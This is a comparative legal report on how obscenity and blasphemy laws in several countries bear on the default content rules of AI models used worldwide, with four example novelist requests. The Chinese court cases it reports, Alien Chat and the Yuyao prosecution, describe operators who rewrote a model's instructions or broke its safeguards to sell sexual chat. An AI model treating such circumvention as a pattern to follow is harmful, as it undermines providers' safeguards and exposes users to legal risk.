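# National laws on artistic expression and the choice of a default for AI models used worldwide

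## The problem, and the legal and technical terms it uses

Nearly every country protects artistic expression in some form but also punishes some of it. The usual grounds are obscenity, insult to religion, glorifying violence, and hatred of a group. Countries draw these lines in different places. For most of the history of publishing this was tolerable, because a publisher knew the law at home and a novel seized in one country could still be sold in another.

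Large language models, the AI programs that write text on request, fit this arrangement badly. The provider, meaning the company that trains a model and offers it to the public or to other businesses, often serves users in many countries with one model and one set of rules. It therefore has to choose a default, which is what the model does when nobody has asked for anything different. A default that suits a novelist in Chicago may expose somebody to prosecution in Shanghai, but if the provider makes the default safe for Shanghai, the model will refuse to write much of the kind of material that American publishers print.

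This report uses four example requests, each from a novelist who wants a model's help with a chapter. One wants an explicit love scene between two adults, another a satire of a revered religious figure, the third a graphic battle, and the fourth a monologue by an extremist narrator. All four are ordinary work in the United States. Chinese courts have imprisoned people who ran sexually explicit chatbots. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad carries the death penalty. Germany's criminal code punishes depictions of cruel violence that glorify it or play it down, which a battle scene could do but seldom would. Russia's law on "extremist activity" is broad enough that an author who writes a convincing fanatic may be taking a risk.

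### The human rights test for limits on speech

Most states have accepted a common standard for judging such laws, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Its second paragraph protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, and its third allows states to limit that freedom under certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, interprets both paragraphs in *General comment No. 34* (2011). It says the right covers artistic expression, and even expression that people may regard as deeply offensive. The right therefore covers all four novelists. The Committee uses a three-part test to decide whether a state may still limit what they write.

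First, the limit must be set by law. A rule counts as law only if the public can find it and its wording is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. A novelist, for example, should be able to tell before writing a love scene whether it would be a crime. The rule may not give officials open-ended discretion, and religious or customary law does not qualify.

Second, the limit must serve an aim that the treaty lists, and it lists only the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health, and public morals. Public morals is the most natural aim for governments to invoke against sexual or irreligious art. The Committee has narrowed it by requiring that such limits rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition".

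Third, the limit must be necessary and proportionate. It must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least intrusive means of doing so, and its harm to expression must be proportionate to the interest it protects. The state bears the burden of proof and must show "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. In support, the UN Human Rights Committee cites *Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004), in which South Korea had convicted an artist under its national security law over a painting but could not explain what specific danger the painting posed.

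A government that wanted to jail the satirist would struggle with the second and third parts. It could argue that it was protecting the rights of believers, since the "others" whose rights count include members of a religious community. But human rights protect people rather than ideas, and they do not protect people from feeling insulted, as Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024) argues in welcoming a report by the UN Secretary-General that took the same position. The Committee concludes that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the Covenant unless they meet the terms of its Article 20, on incitement. Not all lawyers agree. Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, describes the Committee's view as widely shared but disputes it, focusing on the aim of protecting public morals.

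Article 20 also bears on the extremist monologue. It obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Such a ban must still pass the three-part test. The Committee adds that offences of "extremist activity" and of "praising" or "glorifying" terrorism need clear definitions. It does not address whether a character's words count as the author's advocacy.

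A general comment is an interpretation of the Covenant and lacks the force of a judgment. The Covenant binds only states that have ratified it, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Its duties fall on states, so a provider whose model refused all four requests would not breach Article 19. A provider can still use the test to separate laws it might follow by choice from laws it would follow only under compulsion. But local police will still enforce a statute that fails the test.

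### The European margin and the American categories

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has much the same structure. A limit must have a basis in law, pursue a listed aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". It differs in who judges necessity, and the leading case on that is *Handyside v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1976.

Richard Handyside owned the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for young people with frank passages on sex. Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* recounts that police seized copies, magistrates fined Handyside £50 under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and the authorities destroyed the remaining stock after a failed appeal. Meanwhile, the book circulated freely in most European countries, and nobody brought proceedings in Northern Ireland. Handyside argued that England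 hardly needed to suppress a book that most of Europe could read without harm.

The Court disagreed. It found no uniform European conception of morals in the laws of the member states. It reasoned that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are better placed than an international judge to decide what morals require and whether a penalty is necessary to protect them. The room the Court leaves each state to decide what its own society needs is called the margin of appreciation. The margin is limited, because the Court keeps the final ruling, and the same judgment holds that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The Court gave particular weight to the intended readers, who were aged twelve to eighteen, and found no violation.

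A book can be lawful in one country and criminal in its neighbor while both countries comply with the same treaty, so a provider cannot derive a European default from Article 10. The judgment does not favor restriction either, since the Court noted that the Convention permits limits on speech but does not require states to impose them. Foster finds that in later cases the Court has been reluctant to interfere with national laws on blasphemy, indecency and obscenity, and as a result has given literary and artistic speech relatively weak protection. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation and decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary. A law against the love scene could therefore be upheld under the European treaty but found to violate the UN one.

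Under the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, courts ask whether speech belongs to one of a few narrow categories recognized by the Supreme Court, rather than whether each limit strikes a fair balance. The categories include obscenity, defamation, true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action. The Amendment protects all other speech, and a law that singles out such speech for its content must meet a standard so strict that few laws survive it. None of the categories covers blasphemy, violence or hate speech as such. The satire, the battle and the monologue are therefore safe from prosecution, and so is the love scene unless it meets the legal definition of obscenity. Like the Covenant, the First Amendment restrains governments, so an American provider may refuse to produce material that Congress could not ban.

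### Making, possessing, publishing and selling

Laws on art differ in which acts they punish, as well as in which content. With a printed novel, the acts are easy to tell apart because different people write, publish, sell and possess it. They are harder to separate when a chatbot writes the text, because a company's computers generate it at the reader's request and perhaps only that reader ever sees it.

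English obscenity law mostly concerns publishing. As Foster explains, the 1959 Act makes it an offence to publish an obscene article, whether or not for gain, or to hold one in order to publish it for gain. It is not an offence to read such an article, or to own one without planning to publish it. (Other statutes do punish mere possession of some material, such as images of child sexual abuse.) A novelist who kept an obscene love scene private would therefore commit no offence under the Act. It is less clear whether the AI company that supplied the scene would commit one, because in *R v Smith* (2012) the English Court of Appeal held that a private online chat with one other person could amount to publishing.

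Chinese courts have faced the question directly in the case of Alien Chat, a chatbot companion app that connected users to a language model from outside China. Its operators had rewritten the model's standing instructions to get past its limits on sexual content. By the time of the arrests in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of them paying. Examiners sampled 12,495 stretches of chat between 150 paying users and the app's AI characters, and classed 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene. These involved 141 of the 150 users. The figures come from the trial judgment, as reported in the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

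The named offence changed at each stage of the case. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces the changes for the Beijing News. Police detained one defendant for making obscene material for profit. Prosecutors approved the arrest for making and disseminating it, then charged only disseminating. In September 2025 the trial court convicted both defendants of making. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court changed the offence to making and disseminating, but left the sentences of four years and eighteen months as they were. Press accounts, which rely on a defendant's family and a defence lawyer, do not give the court's reasons. The result suggests that in China sending private answers to many separate users can count as dissemination, but a single verdict without published reasons is weak evidence of a general rule.

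A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has explained more fully what counts as making obscene material. Six people had broken the safeguards of a base model and sold access to sexual chat and images. They argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that the defendants were the makers because they had built the framework within which users acted and had substantive control over the output. The judge, quoted in the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), also urged courts to distinguish public circulation from closed interaction when they weigh such cases. On this view, keeping the interaction private may lead to a shorter sentence but does not excuse the act.

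Selling is the easiest of the four acts to recognize. In October 2026 a court in Jinhua, in the same province, convicted seven people who had used AI software to draw obscene pictures of cartoon characters and sold them in fan groups. 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) puts the total at more than 130,000 images and 160,000 yuan. The offence was making, copying, selling and disseminating obscene material, and all seven received suspended sentences.

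The Jinhua defendants were users of an AI tool. In the other two cases, the defendants were developers (people who build a product on a model) who had deliberately defeated their model's safeguards. None of the three cases decides what would happen to a provider whose own default had produced the love scene.

### How a provider sets what a model does

A provider can act on any of these laws in three ways. The most fundamental is training. The model first learns from a very large body of text, and the provider then trains it further to give the kinds of answers the provider wants. The second is written instructions that the provider or a developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. The third is filters, which are separate programs that check requests before the model answers them, or answers before the user reads them, and can block either.

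Some of these layers are easier to vary by country than others. The same trained model usually answers everyone, so a rule learned in training tends to apply everywhere. Instructions and filters can depend on the user's account, age or apparent location. A provider that wanted to withhold the religious satire only in Pakistan would most likely use instructions or filters.

Training is also imprecise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow its written rules. It explains that training can lag behind a change in the rules or teach something that contradicts them, that no training process covers every situation, and that a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not produce good behavior in a new setting. A published rule about love scenes is therefore evidence of what a company intends, but finding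 out how its model handles them requires measuring the model's behavior.

Since the provider, the developer and the user can all give instructions, the model needs an order of authority for cases where they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, has five levels:

- *Root* rules come only from the rulebook, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
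- *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by kind of user. Developers and users cannot.
- *Developer* instructions come from the business that built the product.
- *User* instructions come from the person typing. Some of the rulebook's own defaults sit at this level too, and they give way only to an explicit request.
- *Guidelines* are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. Asking for a realistic pirate voice is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

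Root and system rules are fixed for everyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two revisions since that October 2025 text, in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the order.

If no fixed rule forbids the love scene, a developer's request for explicit scenes in a romance-writing product overrides any milder default. If the novelist is using a homework helper whose developer has excluded sexual content, that exclusion overrides the novelist's request. The default applies only when neither the developer nor the user has stated a preference about such content. For the extremist monologue, a novelist may paste in a draft chapter whose narrator gives the reader commands. Under the OpenAI rules, quoted text has no authority of its own, so the model should treat those commands as material to work on, not as orders.

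Users typically cannot see system messages or developer messages. OpenAI has committed to being open about significant changes it makes to a model's behavior because of local law, but it does not require developers who build on its models to do the same. A novelist whose request is refused in a developer's product may be unable to tell whether a law, the provider or the developer caused the refusal.

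## Comparing obscenity law for books, pictures and generated text

A novelist's explicit love scene between two adults raises two questions under any obscenity law: whether it is sexual in a way the law punishes, and whether its artistic value makes a difference. Countries differ most on the second. In the United States, a work of serious artistic value is not legally obscene. In England, the same work may be obscene, and the accused must then establish an artistic merit defence, a rule that excuses otherwise punishable content because of its value as art. Japanese courts consider artistic value only to the extent that it reduces the work's sexual effect. For the provider of an AI model, these differences determine who must prove what about a scene the model wrote.

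### Value as part of the definition: the United States and China

The American test comes from a case about junk mail. Marvin Miller sent out brochures for illustrated sex books, and five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), the justices held that a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

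- An average person, judging by the standards of the community today, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The third condition replaced a rule under which prosecutors had to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", a burden the Court considered almost impossible to meet. Prosecutors can more easily show that a work lacks "serious" value, and the opinion repeats an earlier remark that a line from Voltaire on the flyleaf will not save an obscene book. Juries may apply local standards only to the first two conditions, and courts have disagreed about whose community counts online. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held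 that a work's value, the subject of the third condition, does not depend on how many local people accept it.

The Court held in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day as *Miller*, that prose can be obscene without any pictures. The love scene might meet the second condition, since the Court's own examples include descriptions of sexual intercourse. But as a chapter of a serious novel, it would almost certainly not meet the third, and the prosecution has to prove all three. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Miller v. California* describes the test as still the guide in this field. The main recent ruling, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), left the test in place for adults and allowed Texas to make pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.

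On paper, China has a similar rule. Article 367 of its Criminal Law defines obscene material as books, films, pictures and other items that depict sexual acts in concrete detail or blatantly promote pornography, but it exempts erotic works of literature and art that have artistic value. Press regulations from 1988 add that an obscene publication is one that promotes obscenity as a whole, could corrupt ordinary people and has no artistic or scientific value. Most of this resembles American law, but the same regulations single out lewd and detailed descriptions of gay sex as a ground for finding a publication obscene.

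Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who makes, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene material for profit. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison, and the most serious cases carry ten years to life. For online material, a 2004 judicial interpretation bases the penalty range on income and the number of files, clicks and members. An income of 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) is enough for a conviction, and 250,000 yuan can put the offender in the highest range.

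In 2018 a court in Wuhu, in China's Anhui province, sentenced a novelist who wrote as Tianyi to ten and a half years in prison over a self-published gay romance that had sold about 7,000 copies. In 2024 police in Jixi, also in Anhui, began arresting people who published on Haitang, a Taiwan-based site for erotic romance. One of its best-known authors, Yunjian, reportedly received four and a half years. Police in the northwestern city of Lanzhou opened a second wave of cases in 2025. Most of the writers were young women who wrote about love between men. The evidence comes mainly from press reports and the writers' own posts, and there is little sign in it that the exemption for artistic value has protected anyone.

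If the novelist published the love scene for money, it would fit the first half of Article 367. The novelist's liberty would then depend on what official examiners thought of its artistic value. The company behind a chatbot is no safer, as the Alien Chat convictions show. Some generated material, however, escapes criminal law. Cao (2026), in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, quotes Lei Jiamao, a Hebei lawyer who believes that much of it falls below the criminal threshold and wants tougher administrative penalties. Police can already detain a person for up to fifteen days for spreading obscene material, without a criminal trial, under a revised public security law in force since January 2026.

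### Value as a defence: England and India

In England and Wales, an article is obscene under the Obscene Publications Act 1959 if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. *Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, explains that the material must be capable of making its likely audience morally worse, and that being filthy or repulsive is not enough. The maximum sentence is five years.

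If the prosecution proves the tendency to corrupt, the defence can still win by proving that publication is for the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art or learning. Juries normally decide obscenity without expert help, but they may hear experts on the public good. In 1960, Penguin Books called 35 witnesses to defend *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an affair between an aristocrat and a gamekeeper, and the jury acquitted the publisher.

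A later acquittal, over the memoir *Inside Linda Lovelace*, did more to end such trials. According to English PEN's *The protection of public health and morals*, it established that a prosecution would be unlikely to succeed against a book of any conceivable literary merit. English PEN notes that neither the Marquis de Sade's *Juliette* nor *American Psycho* was prosecuted.

The Crown Prosecution Service now advises that a charge is unlikely if the sexual activity is consensual, it causes no serious harm, it has no link with other crime, and the likely audience is neither under 18 nor otherwise vulnerable. The love scene meets the first three conditions. The fourth depends on who uses the product. A provider's risk under this Act therefore depends more on whether it keeps children out, for instance by confining explicit writing to an adult mode, than on how explicit the prose is. The guidance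 is charging policy, so it could change without a vote in Parliament. The statute has been stable, and the official text of the *Obscene Publications Act 1959* (1959) lists no outstanding changes to section 2, which creates the offence.

India inherited an older English test, from *R v Hicklin* (1868), under which judges asked whether a publication could corrupt people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences". The Indian Supreme Court applied this test in *Ranjit Udeshi* (1964) to uphold a bookseller's conviction over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, four years after a London jury had cleared the book. The Court abandoned *Hicklin* in *Aveek Sarkar v State of West Bengal* (2014), after a magazine and a newspaper had reprinted a nude photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker and his fiancée. The couple had posed for it as a protest against racism. The Court held that judges should take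 the view of an average person applying contemporary community standards, and that nudity alone is not obscene.

Section 294 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced India's colonial one in July 2024, now applies. Mohanty's *IPC Section 292* lists the main changes from the old section as higher fines and an express reference to content displayed in electronic form. Under the text reproduced on the legal website Lawgist, material is obscene if it is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest, *or* tends to deprave and corrupt. In *Mani @ Subramaniyam v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of India stated the test as requiring all three. That reading helps writers, but the case was about insults shouted during a land dispute, so a court trying a publisher might give it less weight.

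In the same judgment the Court relied on its 1985 ruling in *Samaresh Bose v Amal Mitra*, which cleared a Bengali novel full of slang and sexual suggestion. In that case the Court had told judges to look first from the author's position for literary or artistic value, and then to imagine the book's effect on readers of every age group likely to read it. The Court thought vulgar writing might disgust or bore those readers without corrupting them.

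The love scene is harder to defend than that novel was, because it consists of a description of an overt sexual act, and the Court observed in 1985 that the novel contained none. The novelist could rely on the exception in section 294 for publications that serve the public good through literature or art, but would have to prove that it applied. Generated text also comes under the Information Technology Act, which punishes both obscene and sexually explicit material in electronic form. In a case about the web series *College Romance*, the Supreme Court of India (2024) threw out charges under that Act after a lower court had treated swearing as obscenity. It did not have to decide how the Act applies to a literary sex scene.

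Section 294 also reaches unusually far along the supply chain, covering importers, advertisers and anyone who takes part in or profits from a business knowing that it deals in obscene objects. A provider that knew a developer was selling obscene stories might be covered. The rules for online services may also tighten. ThePrint reports that the government has proposed to the Supreme Court sweeping amendments to the 2021 rules for online platforms and digital media, after a public outcry over remarks by two social media influencers.

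### Harm and artistic purpose in Canada

Canada's Criminal Code treats a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or together with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Courts long judged whether exploitation was undue by what the community would tolerate. The Supreme Court tied that question to harm in *R v Butler* (1992), a case about a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented hard-core videos. *Obscenity* (Robertson, 1992), a paper for the Canadian Parliament, sets out the reasoning of Justice Sopinka, who wrote for the Court.

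Sopinka divided pornography into explicit sex with violence, explicit sex that degrades or dehumanizes people, and explicit sex that does neither. Violent material is almost always obscene. Degrading material is obscene if it carries a substantial risk of harm, which Sopinka defined as predisposing people to antisocial conduct such as mistreating women. Canadians generally tolerate the third kind, which is lawful unless its production involved children. The standard is what people would tolerate *others* seeing, rather than what they would choose to see themselves.

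Judges consider a work's artistic purpose only if it fails this test. They ask whether the sexual material is the main object of the work or has a real role in a wider artistic or literary purpose, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of expression. This protects the artist more than the English defence, under which doubt about the public good counts against the accused. The love scene does not need the artistic test, because it shows consensual sex without violence or degradation. A darker novel with a scene of sexual humiliation would need it, and would probably pass if the scene served the plot.

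The weak point of the *Butler* test is the evidence of harm. Sopinka accepted that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to establish, and held that Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for its fears. Civil liberties critics objected that officials could then find harm in whatever they found distasteful. Their objection gained some support in *Little Sisters* (2000), where the Supreme Court found that customs officers had discriminated against a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver by repeatedly holding up its imports. The court nevertheless kept the test and said that it applies equally to gay and straight material.

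### Japan's separate treatment of text and images

Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene material with up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 2.5 million yen, or both. The Code does not define "obscene", but the Supreme Court did in 1957, when it upheld the convictions of the translator and publisher of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. It defined obscene material as material that needlessly stimulates sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. The judges accepted that the novel was art but held that a work can be both artistic and obscene, so the book's quality was no defence.

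Later rulings gave more weight to a work's artistic qualities. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the method of determining the obscene nature of a document* (1980) requires courts to consider, among other things, how detailed the sexual passages are, how large a part they play, how they relate to the work's ideas and structure, and how far its artistic qualities moderate the sexual stimulus. A court then decides whether the text as a whole appeals mainly to the reader's sexual interest. The justices found the story in that case, *Yojohan fusuma no shitabari*, obscene because a vivid account of intercourse formed its core "in terms of both quantity and quality".

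By this standard the love scene is safe inside a long novel about something else. Printed alone, it would be nearly all core.

The rule is stricter for images. The artist Megumi Igarashi, who works as Rokudenashiko, made a 3D scan of her own genitals, sent the data to six people who had funded her work, and sent discs of it to three customers. Police also charged her over some decorated figurines, but the trial court accepted these as "pop art" (The Irish Times, *Vagina figurines are art, not obscenity, Japanese court rules*). She defended sharing the data by arguing that her supporters could use it to make their own works, and that this shared project was the art. The Supreme Court dismissed her appeal in July 2020, leaving her with a ¥400,000 fine (The Japan Times, *Japan top court rejects vagina kayak artist's obscenity appeal*, 2020).

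In *Judgment concerning the method of making examination and determination*, the Supreme Court of Japan held that a court deciding whether a picture's artistic nature softens its sexual stimulus should consider only the picture as it appears on a screen or in print. The artist's message and the audience's participation were irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a user who asks an image generator for an explicit picture as part of a conceptual work could not rely on the concept.

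The ruling does not govern text, to which the 1980 factors still apply. Past cases also suggest that prose carries little risk today. 山田太郎事務所's *このままでいいのか！？刑法175条* (2022), a briefing by a Japanese politician's office, lists seven convictions and three acquittals under Article 175. The listed convictions after the 1980 ruling concern photographs, a manga and Igarashi's data. However, the list is a selection, and Article 175 still covers documents.

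### Works that are both pornography and art

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the Japanese judges of 1957 that a work can be both pornographic and artistic, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Mutzenbacher* decision of 1990 concerned a 1906 novel written as the memoirs of a Viennese prostitute. The youth protection authority had put the book on its list of works harmful to minors, which restricts advertising and sale but doesn't ban a book for adults. Lower courts had let the listing stand without weighing the book's claim to be art. The Constitutional Court held that the constitution's guarantee of artistic freedom can cover a pornographic novel, and that the authority must weigh that freedom against the protection of minors in each case. The authority later listed the book again and removed it only in 2017.

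The German love scene is therefore lawful between adults regardless of its artistic merit. Section 184 of the Criminal Code mainly punishes making pornography available to people under 18, so a provider in Germany, as in England, has to consider its users' ages.

The European Court of Human Rights sets outer limits on such laws. In *Müller v Switzerland* (1988) it considered three large paintings of sexual acts that Josef Felix Müller had made on the spot for a public exhibition in Fribourg. Entry was free and open to all ages, and a father complained after his daughter reacted badly. The Swiss courts fined the artist and the organisers and confiscated the paintings. The European Court accepted that Article 10 of the Convention protects artists, but it found no violation because of the margin of appreciation it had set out in *Handyside*. The authorities returned the paintings that year.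 Swiss law now exempts works whose cultural value deserves protection.

*Akdaş v Turkey* (2010) shows a limit to the margin. Turkish courts had fined a publisher over a translation of Guillaume Apollinaire's 1907 erotic novel *Les onze mille verges* and ordered the seizure of all copies. This time the European Court found a violation, reasoning that a state may not use its margin to keep readers of one language from a work that belongs to the European literary heritage. That reasoning does little to help the novelist with a new love scene, which has no long publishing history. The novelist's better argument is that a chatbot writes the scene for an adult who asked for it, whereas Müller's paintings confronted passers-by.

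### Fictional material involving minors

Countries also differ on fictional or drawn sexual material involving minors. England has a separate offence of possessing prohibited images of children, which covers drawings. Canada's definition extends to written works, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography*, with a narrow exception for private works of the imagination. Japan's child pornography statute protects real children, and *ＣＧ描画画像の「児童ポルノ」該当性* (前田, 2020) discusses how it applies to computer graphics based on photographs of them. In the United States, wholly fictional material is generally punishable only if it is obscene. Major providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prohibit sexual content involving minors even where local law allows it.

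### Applying the tests to what a model writes

The table sets the national laws side by side, leaving out the special rules on minors.

| Country | What is punished | How art counts | Who can be punished | Latest leading ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Patently offensive sexual content that appeals to prurient interest | Serious value takes a work outside the definition; the prosecution must prove its absence | Mainly distributors and sellers; the Constitution protects private possession at home | *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), on age checks; *Miller* still defines obscenity |
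| England and Wales | Material that tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience | Public good defence, which the accused must prove | Publishers, including those who send it to one person, and holders who plan to publish for gain | *R v Smith* (2012), on private online chat |
| Canada | Undue exploitation of sex, judged by risk of harm | A real artistic purpose saves the work; doubt favours expression | Makers, publishers and distributors, but not private viewers | *Little Sisters* (2000), which kept the *Butler* test |
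| Japan | Material that needlessly arouses desire and offends sexual shame and morals | Only as far as it softens the sexual stimulus | Distributors, public exhibitors and those who hold it for paid distribution | Rokudenashiko (2020), on visual data |
| India | Lascivious, prurient material that tends to deprave and corrupt | Public good exception, which the accused must prove | Sellers, makers for sale, importers, advertisers and those who knowingly profit | *Mani* (2026), on obscene and merely vulgar words |
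| China | Concrete depiction of sexual acts or blatant promotion of pornography | Works of artistic value are exempt on paper | Makers, copiers, publishers, sellers and disseminators | Alien Chat appeal, decided in Shanghai on 3 December 2026 according to the Beijing News |
| Germany | Mainly giving pornography to people under 18 | Authorities must weigh artistic freedom against youth protection | Those who offer it or make it accessible to minors | *Mutzenbacher* (1990) |

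These tests were all developed for finished works, which a model rarely produces. Judges in the United States, Canada, Japan and India consider the work as a whole. If a novelist asks a model for a single scene, the whole could be the scene, the conversation or the novel in which the scene will appear. The choice could decide a case in Japan, where courts consider how much of a work is sexual. A scene may be entirely sexual but make up only a small part of the novel. None of the leading rulings in the table settles what counts as the whole. The Chinese examiners in the Alien Chat case assessed separate stretches of chat, which is the approach least favourable to a writer.

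A provider can see what the user has supplied, though not the finished novel. A draft manuscript, an outline or an account of what the scene is for would help establish literary purpose. A developer whose product generates only sexual encounters would have trouble pointing to any larger work.

The burden of proof adds to the difficulty. An American prosecutor would have to show that the love scene lacks serious value, whereas in England or India the defence would have to show that publishing it served the public good. The obvious witness is the novelist, whom the provider may not know and who may never publish the book. This burden seldom matters in England for an ordinary scene between consenting adults, because prosecutors are unlikely to bring a charge, but it could matter in India.

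Written erotica for adults carries a modest legal risk in the United States, Canada, England, Germany and, in practice, Japan. The risk is uncertain in India and serious in China. Pictures are riskier than prose in several of these countries. Japanese courts judge an image without regard to the ideas behind it, and England punishes possession of extreme pornographic images but has no equivalent offence for adult prose. A provider that generates both text and images would have legal grounds for giving them different defaults.

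## Comparing blasphemy and religious insult law

A novelist who satirizes a revered religious figure commits no crime in New York but could face a death sentence in Lahore. Many countries' laws fall between these two, and they differ in what they protect. Some protect a religion itself, so the words alone can be a crime. Others protect believers' feelings, and the prosecutor must usually prove that the writer meant to hurt them. Still others protect public order, so a case depends on whether the words could cause a disturbance.

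### Religion, feelings and public order

Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code, added in 1986, protects the religion itself. It punishes anyone who defiles the name of the Prophet Muhammad, whether by words, pictures or "imputation, innuendo, or insinuation, directly or indirectly". Most satire works by insinuation, so this wording can cover it. The section does not mention intention, artistic purpose or publication. It allows either death or life imprisonment, but the Federal Shariat Court ruled in 1990 that only death is compatible with Islam. In March 2024 a court in Punjab sentenced a 22-year-old student to death over images shared on WhatsApp. Pakistan has never executed anyone for blasphemy, though mobs have killed dozens of people accused of it.

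India's law protects believers' feelings. Section 299 of its new criminal code, which replaced section 295A of the colonial code in July 2024, sets a prison term of up to three years for insulting the religion of any class of citizens with "deliberate and malicious intention" to outrage their feelings. India's constitution allows limits on speech for public order but does not mention religious feelings, so when the Supreme Court upheld the old section in 1957, it argued that such deliberate insults tend to disturb public order. In 2017 the Court threw out a case against the cricketer M. S. Dhoni, whom a magazine cover had drawn as the god Vishnu, and held that a careless insult is not a crime. A serious satirist would therefore have a good defence at trial, but could still be arrested before then, since police do not need a warrant to arrest a suspect under section 299.

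Section 166 of the German Criminal Code punishes reviling a religion only if the manner is likely to disturb the public peace. Article 216(3) of Turkey's Penal Code, on publicly degrading the religious values of part of the population, has a similar condition. Although laws of this kind seem the narrowest, they allow what critics call a heckler's veto, because the case against a satire's author gets stronger the more violently people threaten to react.

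England and Wales abolished their blasphemy laws in 2008, followed by Norway and Iceland in 2015, Malta in 2016, Denmark in 2017, Canada in 2018, Greece and New Zealand in 2019, and Ireland in 2020. Most of these countries still punish incitement to hatred against believers.

The United States reached the same position through its courts. New York withdrew the licence of Roberto Rossellini's short film *The Miracle* for being "sacrilegious". In the film, a peasant woman takes a stranger for Saint Joseph and believes that the child she then conceives is holy. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court held unanimously that films are protected speech and that a state's interest in shielding religions from unwelcome views cannot justify censoring a film in advance. The ruling concerned licensing rather than criminal punishment. A few states still have old blasphemy statutes, but under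 current First Amendment law a conviction would almost certainly be overturned on appeal.

### Denmark's law on scriptures and its exemption for art

Six years after repealing its blasphemy law, Denmark created a new offence in response to a series of public Quran burnings. End Blasphemy Laws' *Denmark*, a campaign group's country page, calls this the return of the blasphemy law. But in the bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af straffeloven* (2023), the justice minister argued that the burnings damaged Denmark's interests abroad and had increased the terrorist threat. The offence is therefore classed among crimes against the security of the state.

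Denmark's law forbids "improper treatment" of a scripture when it is done in public or meant to be spread widely, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison. It covers writings of major importance to a recognized religious community, as well as objects that look like them. The bill's explanatory notes limit the offence to physical acts against physical books, such as burning, soiling or tearing. Wrapping a scripture in bacon would be an offence, but wrapping it in a rainbow flag would not. The law does not cover drawings or written and spoken criticism, so publishing a cartoon of Muhammad remains legal (Library of Congress, 2023). The novelist's satire and a generated picture of a burning scripture are therefore legal too.

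The Danish statute does not contain the exemption for art, as shown by the enacted wording in a circular from Rigsadvokaten, the director of public prosecutions. The exemption appears only in the explanatory notes, as the government acknowledged in a press statement (Ritzau, *Majority in Danish Parliament adopts ban on Quran burnings*). It still has some force, because Danish police, prosecutors and judges use such notes to interpret a law, as Vinding explains in *Ceci n'est pas un Coran*.

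Under the notes, art is exempt only if the improper treatment is a minor part of the work. A director may burn a scripture in one scene of a feature film, and a singer may normally tear up a Bible during an opera. The ban applies if the act is the whole work or its centre, or if someone presents the act as art only as a pretext. Courts may consider whether the venue usually shows art, whether the people involved usually make it, and whether the audience came for it.

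This favours some art forms over others. While the bill was pending, Akademiraadet (2023), a Danish council on the visual arts, objected that the distinction was imprecise and mainly helped film and theatre. In August 2023, for example, the Persian-Danish artist Firoozeh Bazrafkan shredded a Quran with a grater outside the Iranian embassy in Copenhagen. The shredding was itself the artwork, so the exemption would probably not cover it today. Bazrafkan returned two years later and mimed the act over an empty table, according to Humanisten's *Banned blasphemy art in Denmark*.

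The first conviction came in May 2025, when a court on the island of Bornholm found the anti-Islam activist Rasmus Paludan and an associate guilty over their treatment of an English translation of the Quran. They had called their event "performance art" and "an art installation". Both said they would appeal. The justice ministry expects to send Parliament a review of the law by the end of 2026.

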